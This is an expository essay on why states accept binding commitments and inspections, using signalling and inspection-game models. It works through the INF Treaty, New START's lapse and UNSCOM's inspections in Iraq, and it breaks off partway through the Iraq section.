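# International Organisations as Monitors and Credibility Devices: How Binding Commitments Signal Intentions and Expose Cheating

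## Why states accept binding commitments and outside inspection

International organisations are standing bodies that states set up by agreement, with their own staff and budgets, to manage some of their common affairs. Many do little more than host meetings, but some hold members to binding rules and send inspectors to check compliance, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear material. Because governments guard their independence closely, scholars of international relations have long asked why any of them accept such rules and inspections. Two answers recur in the literature. Joining a demanding institution may show other states that a country is a trustworthy partner. Monitoring, which means gathering information on what the parties to an agreement are doing, may also expose cheating early enough that no state finds it worth trying. Political scientists developed both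 arguments between the 1970s and the 1990s, mostly about weapons and trade, and advocates of international limits on AI now draw on them.

### Two states that would both gain from restraint

Suppose two states can each build a new weapon or hold back. Both would rather that neither had the weapon than that both did, but each would be worst off if it held back alone. Jervis (1978) gave a classic account of this problem in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*. Steps that make one state safer tend to make the other less safe, and with no authority above them, the two find it hard to act on their shared interest. Jervis used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, to work out what makes cooperation more likely. The chances improve when a cheat gains little and its victim loses little, when both sides would benefit greatly from joint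 restraint and suffer greatly from joint arming, and when each expects the other to cooperate. It also helps if defence is easier than attack and if defensive forces look different from offensive ones.

Two states that have no wish to cheat can still fail to keep a bargain if each suspects that the other might cheat. Suppose a state values joint restraint at 3, arming while the other holds back at 2, joint arming at 1 and holding back alone at 0. It would keep a bargain with a partner that had the same preferences. If it believes there is a probability q that its partner is a cheat and will arm, holding back is worth 3(1 − q) and arming is worth 2(1 − q) + q, so it holds back only when q is below one half. If holding back alone is instead worth −6, as it might be with a weapon that could decide a war, the state holds back only when q is below one in eight. Two honest states that each see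 a one-in-five chance that the other is a cheat will then both arm.

Three separate problems lie behind this kind of failure. They call for different remedies, and much confusion comes from running them together.

One difficulty is that other governments cannot directly observe a state's *type*, meaning its underlying preferences, above all whether it would rather keep a bargain or exploit it. Robert Keohane, in *After Hegemony* (1984), compared this difficulty to the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market. Buyers cannot tell whether a car is sound, so they offer less than a sound car is worth. Owners who know their cars are sound therefore keep them, and sales that would have benefited both sides never happen. A trustworthy state has a similar problem, because a cheat can also announce good intentions. Threats can be doubted for the same reason. In July 1914 the German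 foreign secretary wrote that some bluster from St Petersburg was certain. Three days later the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia.

A government may also make a promise sincerely and still be unable to bind its successors, or itself in five years' time. Keohane noted that governments sometimes sign agreements in good faith, assuming that conditions will stay favourable, and then cannot deliver when conditions worsen. The problem is harder for a rising power, which cannot now rule out using strength it does not yet have. A weaker neighbour may refuse a deal for that reason alone, even if it understands the rising power's preferences perfectly. Both kinds of government lack a *credible commitment*, a promise that others believe because breaking it would leave the promiser worse off than keeping it.

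States can also hide their conduct. A partner that cannot see inside a laboratory or missile plant has to guess what is happening there. Hidden conduct makes it even harder for a state to bind its future self, because a penalty for breach has no force when nobody can tell that a breach has occurred.

### Sinking costs and tying hands

A dishonest state can make promises as easily as an honest one, so a state that wants to be believed has to do something a cheat would not. A *costly signal* is an act that reveals a state's type because an untrustworthy state would lose too much by imitating it. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two kinds. *Sinking costs* means accepting a loss now that the state cannot recover whatever it does later. His example is a leader who mobilises troops, which costs money immediately. *Tying hands* means arranging to suffer a loss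 later only if the state breaks its word, as when a leader makes a public pledge knowing that voters will punish a retreat.

Fearon wrote about threats in a crisis, but he meant the distinction to cover commitments and grand strategy too. In his model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this raises the risk of war. This is because a leader whose hands are tied loses nothing if the other side gives way, but cannot easily back down if it does not.

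Most real acts both sink costs and tie hands. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilising troops does both, because it costs money and improves the odds of winning, and that bluffing becomes possible again once a model allows for this. Joining an international organisation also does both. An applicant may have to rewrite its laws or open its accounts before the members admit it, and it cannot recover that expense. After admission, it faces penalties only if it breaks the rules.

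Demanding entry requirements can show which states are trustworthy. Suppose membership is worth 10 to a trustworthy state, which expects years of cooperation, and 4 to an untrustworthy one, which expects a quick gain and then expulsion. If the burden of meeting the requirements is 2 on the same scale, both states apply and the members learn nothing. If it is 12, neither applies and a good partner stays outside. If it is between 4 and 10, only the trustworthy state applies, so joining shows that a state is trustworthy. The political scientist Andrew Kydd has applied similar reasoning to conciliatory gestures between rivals.

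The example assumes that a cheat gains less from entry than a trustworthy state does, but often it gains more. A state that plans to arm in secret while its partners disarm might value membership at 12, compared with 10 for the trustworthy state. No entry burden can then keep out only the cheat, because the cheat will accept any burden the trustworthy state will accept, and a burden between 10 and 12 would admit only cheats. A penalty for breach can still separate the two, because honest members would not incur it. Suppose the penalty is 9. If members were certain to discover every violation, membership would be worth only 3 to the cheat, and an entry burden between 3 and 10 would deter it while still admitting the trustworthy state. If they discover one violation in five, the expected penalty is 1.8, membership is still worth 10.2 to the cheat, and the screening fails. With these figures,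 the chance of discovery must exceed 2/9, or about 22%, before any entry burden can separate the two. Signalling therefore depends on monitoring when a cheat has more to gain from membership than a trustworthy state does.

States may tie their hands less tightly than their commitments suggest. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, models institutions as weak commitments combined with costly signals, and cites Brett Ashley Leeds's finding that members of military alliances break their commitments in wartime about 25% of the time. That rate is high for one of the most solemn kinds of treaty, though allies still keep their word in about three cases out of four. Reiter (2025), in the *Introduction* to *Untied Hands*, disputes the older idea, which the economist Thomas Schelling developed in the 1950s, that a state should make its threats credible by giving up its freedom to back down.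 Reiter argues that governments prize that freedom and mostly avoid surrendering it. If he is right, the commitments that states do accept will tend to include ways out, and outsiders should look at what a state would lose by using them before they take much comfort from its signature.

### How likely detection has to be

Monitoring does not have to catch every violation in order to prevent them. Let G be what a state gains from a violation that nobody discovers, and L what it loses if somebody does, both measured against the position of a state that complies. Let p be the *detection probability*, the chance that inspectors or others discover the violation within a stated time. The violator expects to collect G with probability 1 − p and to lose L with probability p, so cheating pays only if

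(1 − p)G − pL > 0, that is, if p < G/(G + L).

With G = 10 and L = 40, the threshold is 10/50, or 20%, so a state that sees a 25% chance of being caught does better to comply. The threshold rises with the gain from cheating and falls as the penalty grows. If the secret weapon is worth 100 and the loss stays at 40, the chance of detection has to reach about 71%. If the gain is 10 but other governments can impose a penalty of only 5, it has to reach 67%.

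Inspectors affect p, the chance of detection, but L, the loss that follows, depends on whether other governments respond to a finding by imposing sanctions, ending the treaty's benefits or rearming. Even excellent inspections deter little if member governments expect one another to ignore violations. Because p is the violator's own estimate, an inspection system also deters less than it could if the violator underestimates its ability to detect cheating.

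The detection probability p also depends on how the violator responds to the inspection scheme. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines an inspection game as a mathematical model in which an inspector checks whether another party is meeting a legal obligation that it may have an interest in violating. The aim is to find a scheme that will, ideally, induce legal behaviour even when the other party plans around it. Suppose one of ten sites hides forbidden work, and inspectors can visit two sites a year and always recognise what they find. If they follow a published rota, the violator moves the work to a site that is not due for a visit, and p is zero. If they choose sites at random, p is 20%, the point at which the violator in the example above is indifferent between cheating and complying. A third random visit raises p to 30% and makes compliance the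 better choice. Choosing at random adds no expense, and under a published rota the third visit would have left p at zero.

Inspectors also have to detect cheating in time. *Timely inspection and deterrence* added a "critical time" to these games, the longest interval within which detection must occur if the agreement is to serve its purpose. If a state needs three months to turn nuclear material into a weapon, an inspector's report in the sixth month comes too late to prevent it. The penalty may also be smaller by then, since other governments are likely to be more cautious with a state that already has a nuclear weapon. A detection probability is therefore of little use unless the period it covers is also stated.

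### What a clean report is worth

Monitoring can deter a state from cheating, but its partners also want grounds for believing that it has not cheated. Schelling asked how the United States could prove to a suspicious Soviet Union that it was not preparing a surprise attack, and concluded, in a passage Keohane quotes, that "evidently it is not going to be enough just to tell the truth". An innocent state needs some way to authenticate the facts, so it may want inspectors as much as its rival does.

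A clean report is more reassuring when inspectors are better at catching violations. Suppose that ten of a hundred states are cheating, so suspicion of any one state starts at 10%, and that inspectors never accuse an honest state. If inspectors catch 80% of violations, they expose eight cheats. Two of the ninety-two states with clean reports are then cheating, so suspicion of each falls to about 2%. If inspectors catch only 30%, seven of the ninety-seven states with clean reports are cheating, and suspicion is still about 7%. By Bayes' theorem, if inspectors catch a violation with probability p, a clean report changes a prior suspicion s to s(1 − p) / (1 − sp).

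Repeated inspections help a weak inspectorate. If each inspection has a 30% chance of detecting cheating, three clean reports in a row would lower suspicion from 10% to just under 4%, provided that the inspections are independent. Often they are not, because inspectors who missed a buried workshop the first time, when nobody had told them about the site, will probably miss it again for the same reason.

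A detection rate of 30% is enough to deter cheating in the earlier example, where the threshold was 20%, but it reassures partners poorly because they may be unsure of G and L. Partners who knew that cheating did not pay would have little suspicion left. But a partner may worry that the other government values the weapon at 100 rather than the assumed 10, in which case a 30% risk of discovery would not deter it. A clean report is evidence that even such a government is complying, but it is weak evidence if the inspectorate often misses cheating.

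Inspectors can also raise false alarms. If ten of a hundred states cheat, and inspectors catch 80% of the cheats but also flag 5% of the honest states, they will on average flag eight cheats and 4.5 honest states, so more than a third of the accusations will be wrong. Someone therefore has to judge, from monitoring and other evidence, whether a party is complying, a step called *verification*. Sensors and inspectors can do the monitoring, but governments usually make the final judgement, and they have their own interests in the outcome.

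Access that proves compliance may also reveal secrets an adversary can exploit, a problem called the *transparency–security trade-off*. For example, an inspector looking for forbidden missiles also learns where the permitted ones are. A state that has kept every promise may therefore still have good reason to refuse inspection, which may be part of why arms control is so rare.

### What an organisation adds

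Two states could promise restraint, agree on penalties and inspect each other without an international organisation. States do write such arrangements into their treaties. In *Trust but Verify*, Abbott (1993) examined the rules for producing information in arms control and other agreements as a separate class, hypothesising that states design them to suit their strategic situation.

Keohane gave the best-known answer. He argued in *The demand for international regimes* (1982) that states want regimes partly because they supply information and make agreements easier to reach. Regimes are the principles, rules and procedures that govern an area such as trade, along with any organisations that serve them. *After Hegemony* later explained how they have these effects. Rules give governments a standard for judging one another's behaviour, and meetings give them a place to do it, so each government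 acquires a record. A good record helps a government persuade others to sign the next agreement. Secretariats can provide unbiased information to all members more or less equally, which reduces the advantage of governments that know more than others.

Rules also make a breach more damaging to the state that commits it. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization, a discriminatory tariff became a violation that justified retaliation and affected the violator's dealings on many other matters, rather than just a quarrel between two countries over one product. In effect, a single encounter became one round in a repeated game. This ties a government's hands without any domestic audience, because the penalty comes from other governments that will remember the breach.

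Openness at home also matters in Keohane's account, because foreign partners cannot tell how deep a closed government's support for an agreement goes and will discount its promises accordingly. He made this point in reply to American officials, who often complained that leaks put their government at a disadvantage. He acknowledged that a regime may not supply the details governments most want, such as how a partner would act under pressure, and that states often bend or break the rules. He also warned that showing an institution is useful does not show that it was necessary, or that another arrangement would have done worse.

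Abbott and Snidal (1998), in *Why States Act Through Formal International Organizations*, asked why states so often set up a formal body when rules alone might be enough. They stressed two properties, centralisation and independence. Centralisation means that one permanent staff does a task for all the members. If a hundred states had to check one another directly, they would need 4,950 bilateral arrangements, whereas a single inspectorate needs a hundred. Independence means that the staff can act with some freedom from any particular member. When a rival accuses a state of cheating, others may suspect a pretext. The same finding is harder to dismiss when it comes from inspectors who gain nothing by it, and governments that want to impose a penalty can cite it. In the deterrence condition, centralisation mainly raises p for a given budget, while independence can raise L by making a joint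 response easier to organise. Independence is always partial, because members fund the organisation, choose its leadership and can refuse to let inspectors in.

### The realist objection

Realists, who explain world politics chiefly by power and states' need to protect themselves, think this argument mistakes an effect of power for a cause of state behaviour. Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, argued that institutions reflect the distribution of power, that the strongest states shape them to serve their own interests, and that institutions matter "only on the margins". In his account, NATO helped keep the peace in Europe as an American tool for managing the Soviet threat, but the balance of power between the two blocs was the main cause of that peace.

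Mearsheimer argues that no state can ever be certain of another's intentions, which may be benign one day and malign the next. If so, a costly signal may reveal what a government wanted when it sent the signal, but little about what its successor will want. This objection applies less to monitoring, because inspectors return. He also argues that states care about relative gains. If a treaty would bring one state 10 and its rival 6, the rival may refuse even with perfect inspection, for fear that the other state will turn the difference into military strength. Mearsheimer complains that theorists such as Keohane treat cheating as the main obstacle to cooperation and have largely kept to economic and environmental questions, where states have less reason to care who gains more.

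Keohane and Martin (1995) replied by asking why major states keep investing resources in institutions if institutions lack significance. They were not persuaded by Mearsheimer's answer that American policymakers dislike realism and so embrace a more comfortable theory. Spending on an institution shows that governments expect something from it, but not that any member behaves differently as a result, since the states that join may simply be those that meant to comply anyway.

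Mearsheimer also concedes more than his conclusion suggests. He accepts that rivals sometimes cooperate, and cites Cold War arms control agreements as deals that roughly matched the distribution of power and satisfied "concerns about cheating". A balance of power can explain why two rivals would accept equal limits, but to satisfy those concerns, each also needed some way to find out how many missiles the other had left.

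## The INF Treaty and New START: inspections between rivals without an international organisation

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, agreeing to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and to let each other's officers watch. The two governments did all the inspecting themselves. From 2011 the United States and Russia did the same under New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that expired in February 2026. The record of the two treaties is good evidence of how much rivals can achieve by signalling and monitoring without an international organisation.

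### From walkout to treaty

The SS-20 was the Soviet missile that most worried NATO. It was mobile, had a range of about 5,000 kilometres and carried three warheads. NATO responded in 1979 by deciding to station American missiles in Western Europe while offering to negotiate. Richter, in *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, puts that force at 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles.

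Talks opened in Geneva in November 1981. President Reagan proposed that neither side should have any land-based intermediate-range missiles. Since the United States had not yet stationed its own, he was asking Moscow to scrap hundreds of working missiles in exchange for a promise not to deploy any. Soviet negotiators offered much smaller cuts and wanted British and French missiles to count on the Western side. They walked out in November 1983, as the first American missiles arrived in Europe.

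A second round began in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader. According to NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*, Washington regarded the talks as a continuation, while Moscow regarded them as new. By then Moscow had more to gain from Reagan's old proposal, because the Pershing II could reach important Soviet targets soon after launch. Gorbachev also dropped conditions that had blocked a deal. He stopped insisting that it cover British and French missiles, and in February 1987 he separated the talks from the dispute over American missile defences. In July he agreed to give up the missiles in Asia as well as those in Europe. In August the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, removed another obstacle by promising to scrap West Germany's own shorter-range missiles.

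Soviet leaders had long refused to admit foreign inspectors. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, trace the refusal partly to fear of exposing military sites and partly to a belief that openness to Western audiences would weaken the Soviet system's authority at home. In the mid-1980s the leadership decided it needed less secrecy. In 1986 it agreed to let foreign officers check on military exercises under a European agreement reached in Stockholm, and a year later it was ready to open missile bases. The Reagan administration then had to consider what Soviet inspectors might see in America. In August 1987 it dropped its own demand to be allowed to visit any suspect site.

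None of this required the two sides to trust each other. When they signed the INF Treaty, the United States was still complaining that a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Egel and Vaynman point out that Moscow did not deal with its earlier violations until 1989, two years after the signing.

### Counting missiles and watching a factory gate

Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union and the United States first exchanged lists of their missiles and launchers, and of the bases, factories and stores that held them, as of 1 November 1987. The Soviet list covered 133 sites in three countries and the American list 34 sites in six, so both governments needed their allies' consent to inspections. By the end of May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, a total of 2,692.

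With such unequal totals, a missile-for-missile timetable would have left the Soviet Union with a large surplus until the end. Richter explains that the negotiators aimed for equal results instead. After 29 months, neither side could keep intermediate-range missiles able to carry more than 200 warheads in total, and after three years neither could keep any of these missiles. The treaty did not limit the warheads themselves. Each side only had to remove them before destroying the missiles.

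The two sides checked compliance with satellites and other *national technical means*, which a state uses to watch another without its help. Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* also lists five types of on-site inspection and a set of cooperative measures. Under one of these measures, Soviet crews opened the roofs of missile shelters on request so that American satellites could look inside.

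| Type of inspection | Purpose | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Compare the declared inventory with what was at each site | Once, 30 to 90 days after the treaty took effect |
| Elimination | Watch the destruction of missiles and launchers | Throughout the destruction period |
| Closeout | Confirm that a site had stopped all work on the missiles | Once for each site |
| Short-notice | Look for missiles at current and former sites | 20 a year for three years, then 15 a year for five, then 10 a year for five |
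| Portal monitoring | Watch what left one missile plant in each country | Continuously, for up to 13 years |

The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* describes the baseline visits as the groundwork for later inspections, because inspectors needed a reliable count to check against. The short-notice quotas gave each side up to 185 visits over thirteen years. Inspectors named the site only after they had landed, and their hosts then had nine hours to get them there. This applied the lesson of the inspection games described earlier, that a visit deters more when the other side cannot predict it.

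Portal monitoring stationed inspectors at missile plants to check what satellites could not. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20 and went on assembling the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile with a similar first stage. The two were hard to tell apart from above when they were in sealed canisters on railway wagons. American inspectors therefore lived in Votkinsk and checked what left the plant, while a Soviet team did the same at Magna, Utah. The Moscow Times (2012) described the American posting as a 13-year mission.

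Such access was unusual during the Cold War. Coe and Vaynman (2019) found in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the superpowers mostly limited weapons they could count without inspectors.

### Kydd's account of reassurance

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, asked how mistrustful states can come to believe each other. He found that two trustworthy states can reassure each other if trustworthy states are willing to take larger risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones.

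Say that a trustworthy state values mutual cooperation at 4, exploiting its partner at 3, mutual defection at 0 and cooperating alone at −6. If it believes with probability t that its partner will cooperate, then cooperating is worth 4t − 6(1 − t) and defecting is worth 3t. Cooperating is the better choice only if t is above 6/7, or about 86%. If the loss from cooperating alone is 2 instead of 6, the threshold falls to 2/3, or about 67%. With these payoffs, for any such loss D, the state needs

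t > D/(1 + D).

Early warning lowers D, because a state that discovers cheating within weeks can respond before it has lost much. Inspections can therefore make cooperation worthwhile with less trust, even if they never change either side's opinion of the other.

Starting with a small deal also helps, because success can lead to a larger deal. A state may accept a small risk now for the chance of a much larger gain later. The 86% threshold still applies to a small deal that leads nowhere, because the possible gain shrinks along with the possible loss.

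In a simple example, two states each see a one-in-three chance that the other is trustworthy. They start with a deal that has a third of the stakes of the main one, and they cooperate on the main deal only if both cooperated on the first. A trustworthy state has an expected payoff over the two deals of about 0.44 if it cooperates at the start and 0.33 if it defects. An untrustworthy state, which values exploitation at 4 and mutual cooperation at 3, has an expected payoff of 0.44 if it cheats at once but only 0.33 if it cooperates first in order to cheat on the main deal. Trustworthy states therefore do better by cooperating on the first deal and untrustworthy states by cheating on it, so each state can tell from the first deal which type the other is.

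In this example, the stakes of the first deal have to be between 31% and 36% of the main deal's. If they are smaller, an untrustworthy state will sometimes cooperate too, because it gives up little by doing so and can then cheat on the main deal. If they are larger, a trustworthy state will not risk cooperating. The range is 57% to 80% when each side sees an even chance that the other is trustworthy, but only 16% to 17% when each sees one chance in five, and diplomats would need luck to hit a range that narrow.

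Kydd applied the model to Gorbachev and interpreted his policies as a series of costly signals. Gorbachev accepted the unequal cuts of the INF Treaty and withdrew Soviet troops from Afghanistan. In December 1988 he announced a unilateral cut of 500,000 men in the armed forces, and in 1989 he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. An expansionist leader would have had strong reasons to refuse these steps, and by the end even very suspicious Western observers had stopped fearing a Soviet attack.

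The INF Treaty was a weaker signal than the missile totals suggest. It removed the threat of American Pershing II missiles to the Soviet Union, while Soviet long-range missiles could still reach every target in Europe that the SS-20 had covered, so even an expansionist leader might well have accepted it. Admitting inspectors would have been harder for a government with something to hide, and giving up Eastern Europe harder still. The history cannot establish that the model is right, because the model allows several outcomes depending on how much the two sides trust each other and how much is at stake, and historians cannot measure either very closely.

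### A laboratory test

Experimenters can set both. In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) had 321 people, almost all undergraduates, play Kydd's game for money at Purdue University. They collected 8,046 observations over 18 sessions.

In each game a computer paired two players at random and assigned each a type, trustworthy or untrustworthy. Players knew their own type but only the odds that their partner was trustworthy, which were one in three, one in two or two in three. In the second and final round, a trustworthy player earned $1 from mutual cooperation and $0.67 from exploiting a partner, while an untrustworthy player earned $0.67 and $1 respectively. Mutual defection paid each player $0.33, and cooperating alone paid nothing. The first round had the same payoffs multiplied by a factor between 0.2 and 2. Between the rounds, players saw what their partner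 had done and earned $0.50 if they guessed the partner's type correctly.

Kydd's mechanism worked in the expected direction. When first-round stakes were lowest, trustworthy players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves, so players learned little from a partner's cooperation. When stakes were highest, trustworthy players made nearly 85% of the cooperative moves, but few players of either type risked cooperating. Two trustworthy players were most likely to end up cooperating when first-round stakes were intermediate.

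Trustworthy pairs cooperated much less often than the model predicts. In 14 of the 18 combinations of odds and stakes, they should always have cooperated in the second round. Averaged over the three levels of trust, actual cooperation peaked at just over 40%. The highest rate for any single combination was 54%, when the odds were two in three and both rounds had the same stakes. When the odds were one in three, trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time, even at middling stakes.

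Much of the shortfall came from excessive caution. Subjects defected 43.4% of the time in first rounds where a rational trustworthy player would have cooperated, and this lost them money. In one high-trust condition, a player who cooperated at the start could expect to earn $0.91, and one who defected $0.65. Defectors also guessed their partner's type correctly less often, 65% of the time compared with 79% for cooperators. Yoder and Haynes conclude that worst-case thinking is a habit only some people have, though some realists regard it as the rational response to a world without government.

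Students playing for cents may not behave like cabinets with intelligence services, and Yoder and Haynes accept that officials might act more rationally. Unlike the negotiators of 1987, the students could not talk to each other and had no inspectors, so they learned of a betrayal only after it had cost them money. The 54% figure therefore measures what signals can achieve on their own in conditions that favour them, which leaves a good deal for monitoring to do.

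### Agreement in a time of doubt

It is surprising that bitter enemies ever sign arms control treaties, given how little they trust each other. *Enemies in Agreement* (Vaynman, 2026) counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which makes them only slightly more common than wars between states. The book argues that rivals are more likely to reach agreement when a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or public unrest unsettles politics inside one of them. Outsiders then become less sure of what they thought they knew about that state.

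Growing doubt about how the other side will behave can lead states to an agreement in two ways. If they were nearly certain that the other would behave well, and so relied on informal restraint, they may begin to *hedge* by writing down the rules and exchanging some information. If they were nearly certain that the other would cheat, they may begin to think a deal worth *risking*, but only with intrusive inspections.

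The formula above helps to explain why inspections matter at middling levels of confidence. A state that is 90% sure of its partner will cooperate even when it would lose 6 by cooperating alone, so it does not need inspectors. A state that is only 10% sure will cooperate only if inspections can keep that loss below 0.11, which is probably beyond any inspectorate. At 50%, inspections need only keep the loss below 1. Good inspections might manage that, so an upheaval that raises a rival's confidence from 10% to 50% can make a hopeless negotiation feasible.

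Vaynman opens with a meeting in a Miami hotel room on 10 September 1987, where Reagan's advisers briefed him on the unresolved points of the INF Treaty. Verification topped the list, and they argued over whether the new leaders in Moscow really meant to cooperate. In late 1986 Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republicans' losses in the midterm elections. Vaynman argues that such doubts probably helped produce the treaty.

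In Kydd's account, rivals need encouraging news about each other before they will agree to a treaty, while in Vaynman's the news need only be confusing. The INF Treaty fits both accounts, because Gorbachev's rise brought both kinds of news. A better test would be a change of leader without any friendly gesture. Vaynman claims only that upheaval makes agreement more likely on average. Upheaval cannot be enough by itself, since leaders change far more often than rivals sign treaties. It can also undo a treaty if it brings to power a government that would rather be free of the limits.

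### The Russian missile and the end of the INF Treaty

The right to inspect ended on schedule in 2001, but the ban on the missiles had no end date. Russia and other Soviet successor states inherited the ban. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, at forbidden ranges. American officials later said that Russia had first flown the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It had then flown the same missile a shorter distance from a mobile launcher. By their account, each test could pass as legal, but the two together let Russia develop a banned missile.

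Russia denied the charge and said the missile's range was 480 kilometres. It also complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles. In January 2019 Russia displayed the 9M729 to journalists and foreign officers. American officials stayed away because nobody can determine a missile's range from a static display. The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019.

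American intelligence had found the violation without inspectors, but the treaty provided for no penalty short of withdrawal, and American withdrawal left Russia free to deploy the missile openly. Proving the violation was also difficult because the evidence came from secret sources. The NATO allies did not jointly endorse the accusation until December 2018, more than four years after Washington first made it. Egel and Vaynman note that governments can share what they learn from treaty monitoring more easily than what they learn from spying, because sharing it does not expose their sources. By 2014, however, there had been no INF inspection reports for thirteen years.

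### New START without its inspectors

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers, deployed or not. *The End of New START*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, lists the means of checking these limits: short-notice inspections at nuclear bases, regular exchanges of data, displays of new weapon types and a promise not to interfere with satellites. A Bilateral Consultative Commission of delegations from the two governments met at least twice a year to sort out problems.

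Satellites can be used to count missile silos and submarines, but not the warheads each missile carries. Under New START, inspectors chose a missile at a base, and their hosts opened its nose and let them count the objects inside, which stayed under covers to hide the design. The inspectors got the number they needed without learning most of what else the visit might have revealed. Before the COVID-19 pandemic there were eighteen such visits a year, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*.

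The two governments agreed to halt inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia then refused to restart them. Russia formally notified Washington on 28 February 2023 that it was suspending inspections and data exchanges, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. President Putin cited American support for Ukraine. Russia still promised to stay within the treaty's limits. The United States responded to the suspension by withholding its own data and barring Russian inspectors.

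For three years running, the State Department stated in its annual reports that, without inspections, the United States could not confirm that Russia was keeping to the limit on warheads. The department never found, however, that Russia had broken out of the central limits.

American experts disagreed about the value of such limits. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *With New START Set to Expire, Experts Foresee a New Era* quotes Admiral Charles Richard, a former head of US Strategic Command, who would not recommend extending the treaty without its verification measures. Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiators, worried more about what would follow if the limits lapsed. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang 2026) reports that she told senators Russia could win a race to load extra warheads onto existing missiles. Gottemoeller has the stronger argument if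 Russia was complying, as the available evidence suggests, but Richard's grows stronger with each year without inspections.

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits informally for one more year. President Trump called it a good idea, but his government never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty", and his officials wanted it to cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. China refused to take part. Six days after the expiry, the Russian foreign minister told parliament that Russia would respect the old limits as long as the United States did. Each government's restraint was now a unilateral policy that it could reverse overnight, and neither could inspect the other's forces. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026) noted that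 no negotiations were under way.

Nothing has replaced the treaty since. On 19 November 2026 the leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, and Putin said that nobody would have to comply with the declaration. A day later his deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said he saw no grounds for a formal dialogue with Washington, with or without China, as Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026) reported. Trump's party had just lost control of Congress, the kind of setback Gorbachev's advisers had studied in 1986, but this time no treaty was under negotiation.

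### What an independent body could have added

With only two parties, a central inspectorate would have saved little effort, and both governments had reason to keep others out. Egel and Vaynman observe that states must trust a third-party inspector to guard their secrets as well as detect violations. The United States and the Soviet Union already knew how to build nuclear missiles, so neither could learn much from seeing the other's warheads under covers. A multinational staff might have passed that knowledge to countries that lacked it.

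Reciprocity also discouraged each side from turning inspectors away, since it could expect to lose its own access in return. This worked well while both valued that access. After Russia decided in 2023 that it could do without it, the American response left both sides with less information, and the inspections, data exchanges and commission meetings all stopped. A host can also refuse inspectors from an international organisation, but the organisation's staff would remain in place to report the refusal to other members and resume work when politics allowed.

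Independent inspectors might also have shortened the dispute over the 9M729. If they had been able to examine the missile and its test records, the NATO allies would not have had to choose between an American accusation and a Russian denial. The inspectors could not have made Russia give up the missile, because no organisation could impose a penalty that would have mattered much to a nuclear power of that size.

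Gottemoeller has called the consultative commission "an all-important mechanism", and for routine questions about data and procedure it probably was. The INF Treaty had a similar body, which met to discuss the Russian missile in 2016 and 2017. Its only members were the two governments in dispute, and nobody on it could rule on which of them was right.

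## Arms inspections in Iraq, 1991–2003: when inspection threatens the inspected state

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council sent inspectors to Iraq with the right to go anywhere, whereas inspectors under the INF Treaty could visit only the sites the two governments had listed. The inspectors in Iraq oversaw the destruction of tens of thousands of weapons, and by 1996 Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes. The United States invaded in 2003 on the grounds that the programmes were still running.

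### The right to go anywhere

Resolution 687, which the Council adopted in April 1991, required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons programme and every ballistic missile with a range above 150 kilometres. The Council gave the nuclear inspections to the International Atomic Energy Agency and created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) for the rest. Iraq carried the burden of proof. As the Arms Control Association explains, Iraq had to declare its weapons in full, the inspectors had to check the declarations, and the Council would then decide whether to lift economic sanctions.

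UNSCOM's inspectors could enter any site without notice, copy records, interview Iraqis, photograph the country from the air and take samples abroad for analysis. The *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007), a history by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, calls these powers unprecedented. UNSCOM had more difficulty getting money and staff. Oil sales under UN control were meant to pay for the inspections, but Iraq refused to make them until 1996, so UNSCOM relied on frozen Iraqi assets and donations from governments. Governments also lent it most of its experts. In 1998, more than 40 of the 60 or so people at its headquarters were still on loan.

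UNSCOM (1998) reported that by March 1998 it had supervised the destruction of 48 operational long-range missiles, 38,537 chemical munitions (some of them empty) and 690 tonnes of chemical weapons agent. It had also demolished Al-Hakam, Iraq's main biological weapons factory.

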